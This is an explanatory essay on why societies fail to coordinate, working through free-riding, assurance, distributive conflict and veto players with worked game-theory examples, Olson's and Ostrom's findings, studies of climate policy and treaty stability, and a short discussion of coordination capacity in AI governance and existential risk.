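# Whether a society that cannot coordinate can address poverty, inequality and climate change, and what that implies for AI governance

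## What does it mean for a society to coordinate?

Coordination, in the broad sense, means that the members of a society reach a joint decision and then carry it out. A town that votes for a sewer, raises the money and lays the pipes has coordinated. Neighbours who agree on days for using a shared well and stick to them have also coordinated, without a vote or an official. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on other people's choices, often use the word more narrowly, for cases such as everyone driving on the same side of the road. Economists and political scientists mostly call the subject collective action, and they have spent some sixty years studying why it fails so often among people who would all gain from it.

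Many writers think that a society that loses the ability to coordinate cannot deal with any other public problem, including poverty, inequality, climate change and dangerous artificial intelligence. The meaning of "cannot" matters here, because people fail to act together for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. At least four of these reasons should be distinguished: free-riding, lack of assurance, distributive conflict and blocked decisions.

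### Free-riding

Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others. The standard laboratory model is the public goods game. Each of n people holds an amount e and chooses how much of it, c, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by r, a number between 1 and n, and splits the result equally among everybody, givers and non-givers alike. Each person ends with

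payoff = e − c + (r/n) × total contributions

If ten people have 10 coins each and r is 3, each coin put in the pot becomes three coins, but the person who gave it gets back only three tenths of a coin.

| Who gives | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 30 | – |
| Nine | 27 | 37 |
| One | 3 | 13 |
| Nobody | – | 10 |

A person who keeps the coins ends up 7 better off than if they had given them, whatever the other nine do. Each person's arithmetic is correct, but if all ten act on it, they finish with 10 coins each when they could have had 30.

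Givers would come out ahead long before everyone gave. If four people gave and six did not, each giver would end up with 12, more than the 10 they would have if nobody gave. But each of the four would get even more by not giving while the other three did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes the general point that a subgroup just big enough to benefit from its own members' contributions, even if nobody else gives, has a free-rider problem of its own.

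A fine of 8 coins for keeping one's money would leave the lone free-rider with 29 coins instead of 37, which is less than they would have had by giving. Tax authorities work on roughly this principle, though they also cost money to run.

### Assurance

In an assurance problem, each person would join if confident that enough others will. In the usual example, which comes from Rousseau, hunters can bring down a deer only together, while anyone can catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) gives a share in a successful deer hunt a value of 4, a hare 3, and hunting deer alone 0. If p is the chance that the other hunter turns up, hunting deer yields 4p on average, which is at least as good as a hare only when p is at least 75%. A hunter who thinks the other has a 50% chance of turning up is therefore right to go after the hare.

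Neither hunter wants to cheat, because coming is each one's best choice if the other is certain to come. A believable promise would therefore be enough to bring them both, without any fine. Two AI developers are in the same position if each would slow down once sure that the other would. If each would rather race ahead while the other slows, they face the earlier problem of the coins and the pot.

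Trust is much harder in large groups. Skyrms discusses David Hume's remark that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If the work fails unless all thousand show up, and the payoffs are the same as in the deer hunt, each person needs to be 75% sure that all 999 others will come. If the others decide independently, each of them has to be about 99.97% reliable.

Free-riding can also turn into an assurance problem, as Skyrms shows with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player version of free-riding. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose there is a 60% chance of another round after each one, and players choose between two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and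 then defect in every later round. Two conditional cooperators expect a total of 7.5 each. A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator expects 7 and leaves the other with 4, while two constant defectors expect 5 each. Repetition therefore makes cooperating the best reply to a conditional cooperator, but players still need to trust each other. With these numbers, cooperating is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to be a conditional cooperator.

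### Distributive conflict

Suppose two towns want a bridge. A bridge at the northern site is worth 6 to the northern town and 2 to the southern one, and the values are reversed at the southern site. Without a bridge, both get nothing. Each town prefers either bridge to none and would honour any deal it signed, but they may still argue for twenty years over where to build it. This is distributive conflict, a dispute over who gains and who pays. It remains even when everyone keeps their promises, so it doesn't help to fine those who break them or to reassure each side that the other will keep them.

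In a harsher version somebody loses outright. A dam brings nine households 5 each and floods a field worth 20 to the tenth. The village as a whole comes out 25 ahead, and the tenth household is quite right to object. The nine could pay 3 each in compensation, which would leave every household better off than before. But any total between 20 and 45 would leave nobody worse off, so the size of the payment is a fresh quarrel, and if the nine have the votes to build without paying, they may simply build. It would be odd to call that a failure to cooperate, since the nine are cooperating very well. (Which description fits climate change better is a matter of real dispute.)

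### Blocked decisions

A veto player is a person or body that must consent before policy can change, such as a second chamber, a president or a coalition partner. Suppose a proposal needs the consent of five veto players, and each independently says yes with probability 0.8. The probability that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the proposal will usually fail even though each player is likely to support it. If it needed the consent of any three of the five, it would pass about 94% of the time.

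The assumption of independence matters a lot. If one party controls all five bodies, they will tend to approve or reject a proposal together, and the true figure could come close to 80%. Real veto players also bargain, which can help or hurt. The American economist Olson (1965) showed how it can hurt in *The Logic of Collective Action*, in his discussion of price-fixing among firms. When everyone has to take part, a single holdout can demand most of the gain in return for joining, so everyone has a reason to hold out.

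Vetoes exist for a reason, of course. The household with the flooded field would have been very glad of one.

### Large groups and small ones

When Olson wrote, social scientists commonly assumed that people with a common interest would act on it, much as one person acts on a personal interest. His book argued that a large group of rational, self-interested people will not, unless something forces them to contribute or rewards them individually for contributing. *Collective action*, his entry in the New Palgrave dictionary of economics (Olson 2008), gives the example of a farmer who would profit from a tariff on imported crops. The farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the farm lobby, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever one of them achieves for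 all, but in a group of a million each gets only a millionth.

The coin game gives the same result. With r at 3 and only two players, each coin put in the pot returns one and a half coins to its giver, so giving is profitable whatever the other player does. With ten players, it returns only 0.3. Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". In small groups, he also described the exploitation of the great by the small, in which the member with the most at stake buys what it wants and the others enjoy it free and see no reason to contribute. He thought this might explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations.

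Large groups that organise usually have what Olson called selective incentives, which are benefits only for those who join or penalties only for those who stay out. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly because it gave members technical journals and help against malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product.

From this Olson drew his most influential claim, that small groups can organise more easily than large ones. An industry of a dozen firms can organise because each firm's share of the gain is big enough to notice, while the millions of consumers who pay for that gain each lose too little to act. Olson reports that 153 of 421 trade associations in American metal products had fewer than 20 members. A small industry can thus win a tariff or a tax loophole even under majority rule. Olson adds in the dictionary entry that most consumers, taxpayers, unemployed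 people and poor people belong to no organisation that works for them as such. He concluded that collective action on the whole favours people who are already well placed. This matters for any argument that blames poverty on a general inability to cooperate, because some groups cooperate well.

He did not think that business as a whole ran the country, because all firms together are also a large group and have the same problems as other large groups. About 5% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers paid about half its costs, and the association could not stop the spread of welfare legislation and progressive taxation.

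The claim about size is too strong as a general law, however. In the coin game, giving becomes less attractive as players join because the pot is divided among more people. Many shared goods are not divided this way. A flood warning is as useful to each household in a town of ten thousand as in a village of fifty. *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (Ostrom, 2000) describes a version of the game in which a contribution of 10 brings every member 5, so it produces 50 in a group of ten and would produce 500 in a group of a hundred. The giver loses 5 in either case. A bigger group is also more likely to contain someone rich or keen enough to pay for the whole good. Size hurts cooperation most where the benefit is divided or where everyone has to join the agreement.

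### Cooperation without a ruler

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, doubted the other half of Olson's premise, that people care only about their own payoff. She collected the recurring results from many experiments with games like the one with the coins. In the first round, people put in 40 to 60% of what they hold, where a self-interested player would put in nothing. Giving then falls, and when players know a round is the last, over 70% give nothing. But if they can talk face to face, they give much more and keep doing so until the end, although nobody can enforce their promises. They will also spend their own money to punish free-riders, which a purely self-interested player would never do, since everyone shares the benefit.

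Ostrom's explanation is that populations are mixed. Besides the egoists, there are conditional cooperators, who contribute to a shared goal if, and to the degree that, others do, and there are people who will punish others even at a loss to themselves. On this account, contributions sink because the most easily disappointed players cut back first, which disappoints slightly more patient players, and so on. For a conditional cooperator, the coin game is closer to the deer hunt, so some of what looks like free-riding is probably a lack of assurance that others will contribute.

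This willingness declines when others fail to cooperate. In one experiment that Ostrom describes, 40% of 136 subjects ranked mutual cooperation above taking advantage of a cooperating partner, even though taking advantage paid more. In another, 72 subjects first played twelve rounds with randomly changing partners, many of whom let them down. Afterwards, 19% ranked mutual cooperation first. The two experiments involved different people in different sessions, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the decline.

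Her field evidence concerns common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, where it is costly to keep anyone out and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Theory predicted ruin unless an outside authority stepped in. In fact, as Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, puts the record, many local communities with enough freedom to govern themselves have done so successfully for long periods, and others have failed to prevent overuse. The arrangements that lasted for generations tend to share eight features:

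1. Clear boundaries settle who may use the resource.
2. Rules on how much people take, when and with what equipment suit local conditions, and people's benefits are in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most of the users can take part in making and changing the rules.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
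6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. The government recognises, at least minimally, their right to organise.
8. In larger systems, small organisations sit inside bigger ones. One kind of large farmer-run irrigation system has five layers, each with its own rules.

The first penalty is often far too small to deter anyone, but Ostrom sees it as a source of information. The offender learns that people are watching, and everyone else learns that they are not alone in obeying the rule. Government recognition matters because without it, anyone who lost a vote could go to the authorities and threaten the whole arrangement. So users have had to change their rules by unanimous consent, which is slow because any one of them can block a change.

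Pranab Bardhan's study of 48 irrigation systems in India, which Ostrom cites, found markedly worse canal maintenance where farmers thought that a local elite had made the rules. Wherever a government agency allocated the water, villagers reported frequent violations. These are correlations, and villages that already get along may be more likely to write their own rules. Experiments point the same way, though. In one, an outside mechanism that rewarded cooperation worked while it was in place, but once it was removed, the players cooperated less than groups that had never had it. Ostrom suspected that weak outside enforcement might be the worst arrangement, because it discourages people from developing their own norms and does little to deter cheating.

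Cooperation still takes more than goodwill. In every long-lived system that Ostrom knew of, the participants spent resources on watching and punishing one another, so Olson was right that something has to hold free-riders back. The field studies show that this need not be a central ruler, but they cover canals and fishing grounds, where people can see who is taking what. Even there, fast migration, a single set of rules from the capital or a rapid change in technology can undo an old arrangement. It is far less certain how much of this applies to a whole nation, where most people are strangers.

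### Five steps, and two things they are not

Collective-action capacity is how well a society can notice a shared problem, agree on a response, decide, enforce the decision and correct it. For example, when a canal is filling with silt, somebody has to notice that less water is reaching the lower fields. Measuring the flow takes work that benefits everyone, so free-riding can begin at this first step. Farmers at the top of the canal, who get their water regardless, then have to agree with farmers at the bottom about who digs. Even if most of them want the same plan, one landowner with a veto may hold up the decision for years. Enforcement is needed so that people dig, and so that those who would dig anyway trust the rest to come. If the digging days clash with the harvest, somebody must be able to change them. Being good at four of these steps does not make up for missing the fifth, so a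 village that enforces its decisions well but never corrects them will keep digging during the harvest.

State capacity is narrower than coordination. It means a government's practical ability to tax, administer and enforce what it has decided. That covers most of the enforcing and, through censuses and statistics, some of the noticing of problems. A country can have honest tax collectors and excellent records even if its parliament has passed nothing important in a decade. Conversely, the fishers and farmers Ostrom studied often had working rules with very little state involvement.

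Democracy is a way of choosing and removing the people who decide, and it most directly affects agreement and correction. An autocrat who faces no other veto player can decide quickly, but he may be the last to learn that a decision was bad if his officials are afraid to tell him. In a democracy, elections, courts and newspapers can expose bad decisions, but more people can block a decision. Whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy doesn't determine how well it manages all five steps.

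A country could be full of well-run groups and still find it very hard to act together. A cartel notices, agrees, decides, enforces and corrects as well as any village, but it does so to charge everyone else more. Olson quotes Adam Smith on tradesmen whose meetings end in "a conspiracy against the public". He argues that organised groups tend to decide slowly and, unless they include a large part of society, have reason to fight over shares of what society already has, even when the country loses more than they gain.

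## Why is coordination said to come before poverty, inequality and climate change?

People usually make only part of this argument, while complaining about Congress, social media or the United Nations. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Reducing poverty and inequality and limiting climate change take joint decisions that people then carry out.
2. Making and carrying out such decisions depends on a general capacity, which a society draws on whatever the problem is.
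3. A society can lose that capacity.
4. Therefore a society that loses it will stall on all these problems at once, and on dangerous AI as well.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends mostly on the second. If societies had separate abilities for taxing and for cutting emissions, they could lose one and keep the other. The first premise is also open to dispute, since cheap solar panels may spread without much agreement, and some quarrels over climate or welfare may really be about who pays. Even if the conclusion holds, a society should repair its capacity to coordinate first only if repair is possible and is a better use of effort than working on each problem with whatever capacity is left.

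In a column for *The Times*, Paul Johnson of the IFS, the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, applied the first premise to three problems at once. He called climate change a classic free-rider problem. On Brexit, he reckoned that probably no more than 100 of the 650 members of Parliament thought it a good idea to leave the European Union without a deal. Yet no deal was what would happen if they agreed on nothing else, and backing a compromise could cost a member his or her job. He thought inequality was arguably the hardest of the three, because tackling it might take coordinated action across the whole population. Each well-off family has good reason to protect its own position and its children's, and a great deal of costly effort goes into this without making society any better off. (Britain did leave with a deal, in January 2020, after an election had changed who sat in Parliament.)

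### Which part has broken?

Writers who accept the argument disagree about where the capacity to coordinate has failed. The broadest account comes from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in its Human Development Report for 2023/24. The report's summary, *Breaking the gridlock* (2024), opens by asking why the world is "so stuck" on development goals, climate, peace and the governance of AI. *Expanding agency for collective action* (2024), a chapter of the full report, argues that countries know enough but fall short when they have to act together at scale. Vaccines and clean-energy technology already exist or arrived quickly. But governments pledged only a little over $600 million to a fund for climate losses, about 0.15% of the highest estimate of one year's losses ($400 billion).

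UNDP describes a vicious cycle. People lose their lives and livelihoods when collective action fails, and those who feel insecure become more polarized and more drawn to populists. The protectionism that often comes with populism then makes the next international agreement harder to reach. Some of the division comes from misjudging other people. Worldwide, 69% of people say they would give up some income to limit climate change, but only 43% think that others would. This looks like an assurance problem, and correcting the mistake might help a good deal if people mean what they say, though they can tell a pollster they would give up income without having to do it.

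Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, thinks the failure lies in how political decisions are made. In *We the People, and the Republic we must reclaim* (2013), he argued that candidates for Congress have to please two electorates, the voters and the funders. He counted as funders the 0.05% of Americans who gave the maximum to any federal candidate in 2010. He said members of Congress spent 30 to 70% of their time raising money, so this tiny group could block reform. He told listeners who cared about climate change or inequality, "Yours is the most important issue, but mine is the first issue".

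He also thought that the United States had lost this capacity quite recently. In *Money and American Politics* (Lessig and Traub, 2014), Lessig said that in 1993 the system "still kind of worked". That date fits poorly with what Congress did afterwards. Clinton's health reform failed in 1994, whereas Obama's passed in 2010. Congress also passed very large climate subsidies in 2022, while private money still paid for campaigns, and then cut many of them back in 2025. Donors may well have shaped all these laws, but they didn't make legislation impossible. Lessig's best evidence for his remedy comes from Connecticut, where 78% of elected representatives gave up large contributions in the first year of a scheme based on small ones. This shows that politicians will change how they raise money, but not yet that they then do more about inequality.

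The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and society, thinks the trouble starts earlier, when a society tries to notice and understand a problem. It argues that climate change, pandemics and nuclear waste have become too complex for schools, news media and public debate to explain. If people cannot make sense of the world together, it says, "we are left with only the game of power". One of its examples is the plan to store American nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which lost its funding under Obama. The Project says this was partly because it is hard to find money for invisible, long-term risks. But many Nevadans understood the plan well and did not want the country's waste in their state, just as a household may not want a dam that would flood its field.

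Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, describes a downward spiral in *The Complexity of Technology's Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially* (Harris and Frueh, 2023). In his account, social media platforms favour whatever holds attention, so the most cynical reading of any official action spreads furthest. Citizens then stop accepting institutions as legitimate, which leaves governments unable to regulate the platforms. His example is the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration disbanded soon after critics called it a "Ministry of Truth", though someone who knew all the facts about the board could still object to it. Harris would begin by having about a hundred representative citizens hear from experts for three days and propose a rule on some narrow question about AI. He thinks nobody could dispute the legitimacy of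 the result, which seems optimistic because anyone who stood to lose from the proposal could ask who had picked the hundred.

Lessig's campaign-finance reform and Harris's social media rules cannot both come first. A new campaign-finance law may require a public that trusts Congress to write it, and new rules for social media may require a Congress that doesn't depend on the industry's money. It is more plausible that the weakest of the five steps, from noticing a problem to correcting a decision, differs between countries.

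### From stalled reform to existential risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord offered a way to think about such general weaknesses in terms of probability. His subject is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. An existential risk factor, as the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* entry defines it, is anything that increases the probability of such a catastrophe. It need not be a catastrophe itself. Ord took the idea from public health. Smoking is not a disease, but researchers can still ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. In the same way,

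contribution of a factor = total risk as things stand − total risk without the factor

Ord puts the total risk this century at about one in six. He has suggested that removing the possibility of war between great powers might cut it by as much as a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points. These are rough personal judgements, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If a society faces four independent dangers, each with a 4% chance of destroying it, the chance that at least one does so is about 15%. Eliminating one danger would lower the total to about 11.5%, and so would better coordination that cut each of the four by only a quarter, to 3%.

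Ord's leading example of a risk factor is great-power war, and treating a society's poor coordination as one too is a further step. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) takes a similar step for AI. It hypothesizes that effects of AI that researchers have already documented, especially on power relations and information security, could make other catastrophes more likely even if nobody ever builds a human-level system.

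*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026 by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, applies the argument to AI safety. It uses the term "collective self-determination" for a society's capacity to form shared judgements about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. This is close to collective-action capacity but also requires accountability, so an efficient dictatorship would not qualify. Citizens have to be able to form and revise their beliefs without systematic distortion, and institutions have to turn what citizens want into decisions and answer for the results. A society can fail at either task, or the connection between the two can break.

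Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue to AI researchers that making a model safe only works if functioning institutions decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it. If AI weakens those institutions, and they list seven ways it might, society will be less able to coordinate against the more dangerous systems that come later. UNDP describes a similar vicious cycle, but there the damage comes through insecurity and polarization, whereas AI can directly affect public debate and the agencies meant to regulate it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that public participation has long favoured organized and well-funded groups, and that cheaper communication could also make new kinds of institution possible. They describe mechanisms but do not estimate how much capacity a society would lose.

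### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that coordination comes first may mean that no progress is possible without it, merely that progress is more likely with it, or that the same general capacity to coordinate helps with every problem. Different evidence would count against each of these readings.

One clear case of a society that had lost the capacity to coordinate and still greatly reduced poverty or emissions would show that coordination is not strictly necessary. But researchers have to measure that capacity separately from results. If they infer it from success, they can explain away every counterexample by saying that the society must have been able to coordinate after all. Taxes collected, laws passed or surveys of trust would be fairer measures, though none of them covers all five steps.

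UNDP's own figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that progress strictly requires coordination. Its Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, fell in 2020 and 2021, but UNDP projected a record high for 2023, while the gridlock continued. Even so, the index remained below its earlier trend, and only about half of the least developed countries were on course to recover from the fall. Slower and less equal progress is roughly what one would expect if coordination helped a lot but wasn't essential.

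A few counterexamples would not disprove the claim that the capacity to coordinate helps on average. Stronger evidence against it would be that countries with more capacity did no better than others of similar wealth, or that good results regularly came before the capacity that was supposed to produce them. UNDP reports some evidence on timing from a study by Algan and others of regions in 24 European countries before and after the debt crisis. Where unemployment rose more, trust in national parliaments and politicians fell more. Bad results can therefore damage trust in institutions, so a simple correlation between such trust and prosperity will overstate the effect of trust.

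If coordination is one general capacity, a country that handles climate change well should also tend to handle poverty well, even after researchers allow for its wealth. Uneven records would count against this view, and there are some. UNDP points out that the world eradicated smallpox and agreed to protect the ozone layer during the Cold War. In the European regions, trust in other people hardly changed while trust in parliaments fell.

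Lessig's interview also describes the defeat of an internet piracy bill. Two weeks before the Senate vote, the bill's supporters said they had the votes to pass it. Then websites went dark in protest, and within 24 hours the supporters no longer had the votes. Many activists thought they had built a "red button" that would work for any cause, but the response was much weaker when they tried to rally people on other issues. Stopping a bill is also easier than passing one, so this success was little evidence that they could get a climate law passed.

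These cases suggest that coordination involves several partly separate capacities. That weakens the argument for fixing one thing first, because improving campaign finance, for example, might do little for international agreements on emissions. Ord's reasoning still applies, since a risk factor only has to affect several dangers somewhat, but the case for addressing that factor first then depends on how many dangers it affects and by how much.

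### Does inequality come first?

The anti-poverty charity Oxfam reverses the order. Its *Multilateralism in an Era of Global Oligarchy* (2024) names extreme economic inequality as a key reason governments fail to cooperate on climate, poverty and inequality itself. The very rich, and the large companies they own or run, pay for lobbying, donate to politicians, influence the media and threaten to withhold investment to keep the rules that made them rich. Inequality is therefore both a cause and an effect of the failure to cooperate. Oxfam cites the economist Gabriel Zucman's estimate that the wealth of the richest 0.0001% of households has risen from the equivalent of 3% of world GDP in 1987 to 13% now.

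Taxation is one of the argument's main examples. Countries compete for investment by cutting taxes on companies and the wealthy, and they all end up short of revenue. Oxfam calls this a prisoner's dilemma and says corporate interests work to stop governments from escaping it. In October 2021, about 140 countries and jurisdictions did agree on a package that included a minimum corporate tax of 15%. Oxfam objects that the rate is too low, that half of African countries took no part in the negotiations, and that the rules for reallocating taxable profits would bring poorer countries only 0.026% of their GDP.

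Those may be good objections, but an agreement among 140 governments is hard to describe as a failure to cooperate. Oxfam's complaint is largely about who gained, as it is with the 1995 world trade agreement on patents. Drug companies lobbied for that agreement, and by Oxfam's account it effectively made every country adopt patent laws that suited them. The companies were a small group with a lot at stake, and they organized well, as Olson would have expected. Oxfam's cases are better evidence that inequality shapes the agreements governments reach than that it prevents agreement.

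UNDP accepts part of the reverse claim. In its surveys, people in the poorest tenth of the population are about three times as likely as those in the upper half to feel they have almost no control over their lives. People with low incomes are also less interested in politics and more likely never to vote. These are correlations, but they suggest a second way that inequality could lead to poor decisions, since politicians have less reason to pay attention to people who don't vote.

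If inequality does weaken coordination, a society that waits for better coordination before tackling inequality leaves one cause of its poor coordination in place. But taxing great fortunes takes a joint decision that countries have to enforce across borders. When each problem makes the other harder to solve, neither is the natural one to solve first, so it makes sense to start wherever existing capacity is enough to achieve something. African governments, for instance, led a successful push to start work on a UN tax convention, although by September 2024 wealthy countries had not supported it.

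Lessig and Oxfam largely agree that wealth turns into political power and that this blocks reform. Lessig would start by making it harder to turn wealth into power, while Oxfam also wants to shrink the fortunes. A country with publicly funded elections and very unequal wealth would be a useful test. If it dealt well with shared problems, that would support starting where Lessig does. If its richest citizens still got their way through lobbying, the media and threats to move their money, campaign finance reform would not have been enough.

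## Is climate change a failure to cooperate or a fight over who pays?

Climate change is the standard example of a problem that nobody can solve without cooperation. Paul Johnson called it a classic free-rider problem, and most economists have treated it that way for more than thirty years. Some political scientists now think this is wrong, and that whether a government cuts emissions depends mostly on who wins and loses at home, and much less on what other countries do. If they are right, penalties for countries that shirk will do little to change the policy of a government that cannot win a vote in its own coal regions.

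### The arithmetic of a climate treaty

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a country that cuts emissions pays the whole cost and gets a fraction of the benefit. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit that any of them cuts is worth 1 to every country, and a country that cuts q units pays q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country that counts only its own benefit cuts one unit. If it counted the benefit to all ten, it would cut ten units. Each country ends up with a net benefit of 9.5 when they all act alone and 50 when they all act together.

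But countries can leave treaties. Suppose the members of a treaty cut emissions by the amount that is best for them as a group, while every country outside it cuts one unit.

| Members of the treaty | Each member gets | A member that quits would get |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A country that quits the ten-member treaty gains 31.5, because the other nine still cut nine units each and it now pays almost nothing. In this example, no treaty with more than three members is stable. The economist Scott Barrett derived similar results in the 1990s and found that large treaties tend to last only where there is little to gain from them.

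In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries that want to cut emissions should form a club, agree on a carbon price and put a tariff on imports from countries outside it. In the example, all ten countries would stay in the club if the tariff cost any country that left more than 31.5.

### Policy without policing

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2018; final version 2020) tested whether governments behave as the free-rider account predicts. They read the strong form of that account as making three predictions: governments will do little until an institution polices free-riding, they will match their policies to what others do, and they will copy a pivotal country such as the United States if it defects. Drawing on quantitative data, archives and interviews with officials, they concluded that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what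 other countries do and whether or not a treaty addresses free-riding.

The dates of early climate policies fit this. Finland began taxing carbon in 1990, and Norway and Sweden did so in 1991, a year before governments signed the UN climate convention, the framework for later climate talks. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding targets but had hardly any means of enforcing them. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005 even though its main trading partners had no matching policy.

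The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, and the EU, Japan and Canada ratified it the following year. In 2011 Canada announced that it was leaving, complaining that the treaty did not cover the United States or China. Canada may have been following the American example ten years later, but it also had a fast-growing oil industry in Alberta that stood to lose a great deal if the country met its target.

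Because of cases like Canada's, Aklin and Mildenberger make a more careful claim, that much of the evidence for free-riding fits their own theory equally well. On their account, climate policy redistributes money within each country. Coal miners, oil companies and heavy industry lose, makers of wind turbines gain, and policy follows whichever side has more power. A government under pressure from its steel firms will say that it cannot act until China does, but so will a government that really fears being exploited. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries and not developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Supporters of each theory can cite one of these two objections as evidence.

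### What free-riders would do

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Comment* that standard models of collective action predict neither reciprocity nor inaction without a treaty. If they are right, Aklin and Mildenberger's tests provide little evidence about whether countries free-ride.

In the ten-country example, each country cuts one unit without a treaty, whatever the others do. Climate policy therefore exists without enforcement or reciprocity. All ten countries are still free-riding, because each cuts only a tenth of what would be best for everyone.

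Reciprocity belongs to a different model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players cooperate until somebody defects. Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence therefore counts against the claim politicians often make that no country will act until all do, but it doesn't count against the basic incentive to free-ride.

But the reply makes the free-rider theory harder to test. If the theory is compatible with action and inaction, and with copying and not copying, researchers cannot test it just by watching who follows whom. It predicts that countries do too little. Checking this requires estimating how much would be best for the world, which means putting a price on damage many decades away.

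The two accounts can also both be true. Suppose a government values a unit of cuts at 0.5 when the coal lobby is stronger and at 2 when the wind lobby is. The domestic fight then determines whether the country cuts half a unit or two units, but in both cases the government ignores what the other nine countries would gain.

### Do countries follow one another?

*Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) found that countries were more likely to pass climate laws after other countries had passed more of them. The free-rider model predicts the opposite if each further emissions cut is worth less than the one before. The paper examined the climate laws that 199 countries and the EU passed between 1990 and 2024. When the rest of the world had passed twice as many laws in one year, a country was about 19 percentage points more likely to pass one the next year,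 compared with an average likelihood of about a third. Two indexes of policy strictness, covering 40 and 50 countries, gave a similar result. A one-point rise in the other countries' average score went with a rise of about 0.85 points in a country's own score.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. In any year, the average for "all other countries" is nearly the same whichever country is left out. A famous summit or a fall in the price of solar panels could lead countries to adopt stricter policies at about the same time and produce the same pattern. Melnick allows for each country's long-term trend and does not present the results as proof of cause and effect.

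American elections provide a sharper test. If other countries make up for what the United States fails to do, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump won in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden won in 2020. After Trump's victory, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month fell by 2 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from zero. After Biden's, it rose by 7 points, compared with an average of about 12%. But the 2020 estimate uses roughly four years of data on either side of the election, a period that includes a pandemic and the 2021 Glasgow summit, for which governments were supposed to update their targets. Melnick reports that the result holds under controls meant to account for such events.

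Melnick's explanation is that countries learn from one another whether green policy pays. In a simple case of the model, each country's benefit is θ × √A, where A is the two countries' total emissions cuts and θ is an economic return that neither knows for certain. A country pays 0.5 for each unit it cuts. The second country to act does best by bringing the total up to the square of the θ it expects.

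If the second country expects 3, it wants total cuts of 9, so it cuts 7 units when the first country has cut 2. If the first country cuts 3 instead and the second learns nothing from this, the second cuts 6, which is free-riding unit for unit. But the second country may take the extra cut as a sign that the first has good reason to think green policy is worthwhile. If it then raises its own estimate to 3.5, it wants a total of 12.25 and cuts 9.25. Once its estimate passes about 3.16, what it has learned outweighs the temptation to free-ride, and it cuts more than the original 7 units.

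Rowan (2025), in *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, studied targets instead of laws, comparing the first targets countries set for the Paris Agreement with their updates around the Glasgow summit. Rowan used spatial regressions, which relate each country's target to those of its partners and give closer partners more weight. Countries pledged more in Glasgow when their closest political partners had submitted strong targets in Paris, a pattern Rowan calls conditional cooperation. The timing makes the direction of influence clearer, since no government in 2015 could copy what its partners would pledge six years later. However, political partners tend to be alike, and a group of rich countries with strong green movements might pledge a lot both times without paying much attention to one another.

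Economists have also calculated that for every tonne the United States has pledged to cut, the rest of the world has pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes, with the highest figure for the middle of the century. This ratio alone cannot establish whether American pledges lead other countries to make their own. The United States produces roughly an eighth of the world's fossil carbon emissions, so if every country had independently pledged the same percentage cut, the others' pledges would add up to about seven times the American one.

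Countries' efforts fairly clearly move together, then, but it is much less clear whether this supports the free-rider theory. Aklin and Mildenberger assumed that the theory predicts reciprocity, so by their test Rowan's finding supports it. Melnick assumed that it predicts the reverse, and so counts a similar finding against it. None of these studies found that countries relax their efforts when another country acts, which is the result a diplomat would most fear.

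### Willing, if others are

Some people free-ride on climate protection in the laboratory. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of six played ten rounds. In each round, every player paid nothing, a medium amount or a larger amount into a climate fund. Players kept their remaining money if the group reached a fixed target, but would probably lose all of it if the group fell short.

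About 40% of participants paid very little and counted on the rest to make up the difference, which the rest often did. Unlike the coin game, this game has a threshold, so covering for a free-rider can be rational. If the group is 10 short and a player still holds 40, it is better to pay the 10 than to face a high chance of losing the 40. Groups failed when too many people held back. In some versions, players also suffered simulated disasters during the game. They paid more just before each one was due, but payments soon fell again.

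The Max Planck Society links these players to the continuing rise in global emissions and calls for binding rules. That is a large extrapolation from a game with six people and a pot of money. Governments have to answer to voters and industries, and the real climate has no agreed total at which everybody is safe.

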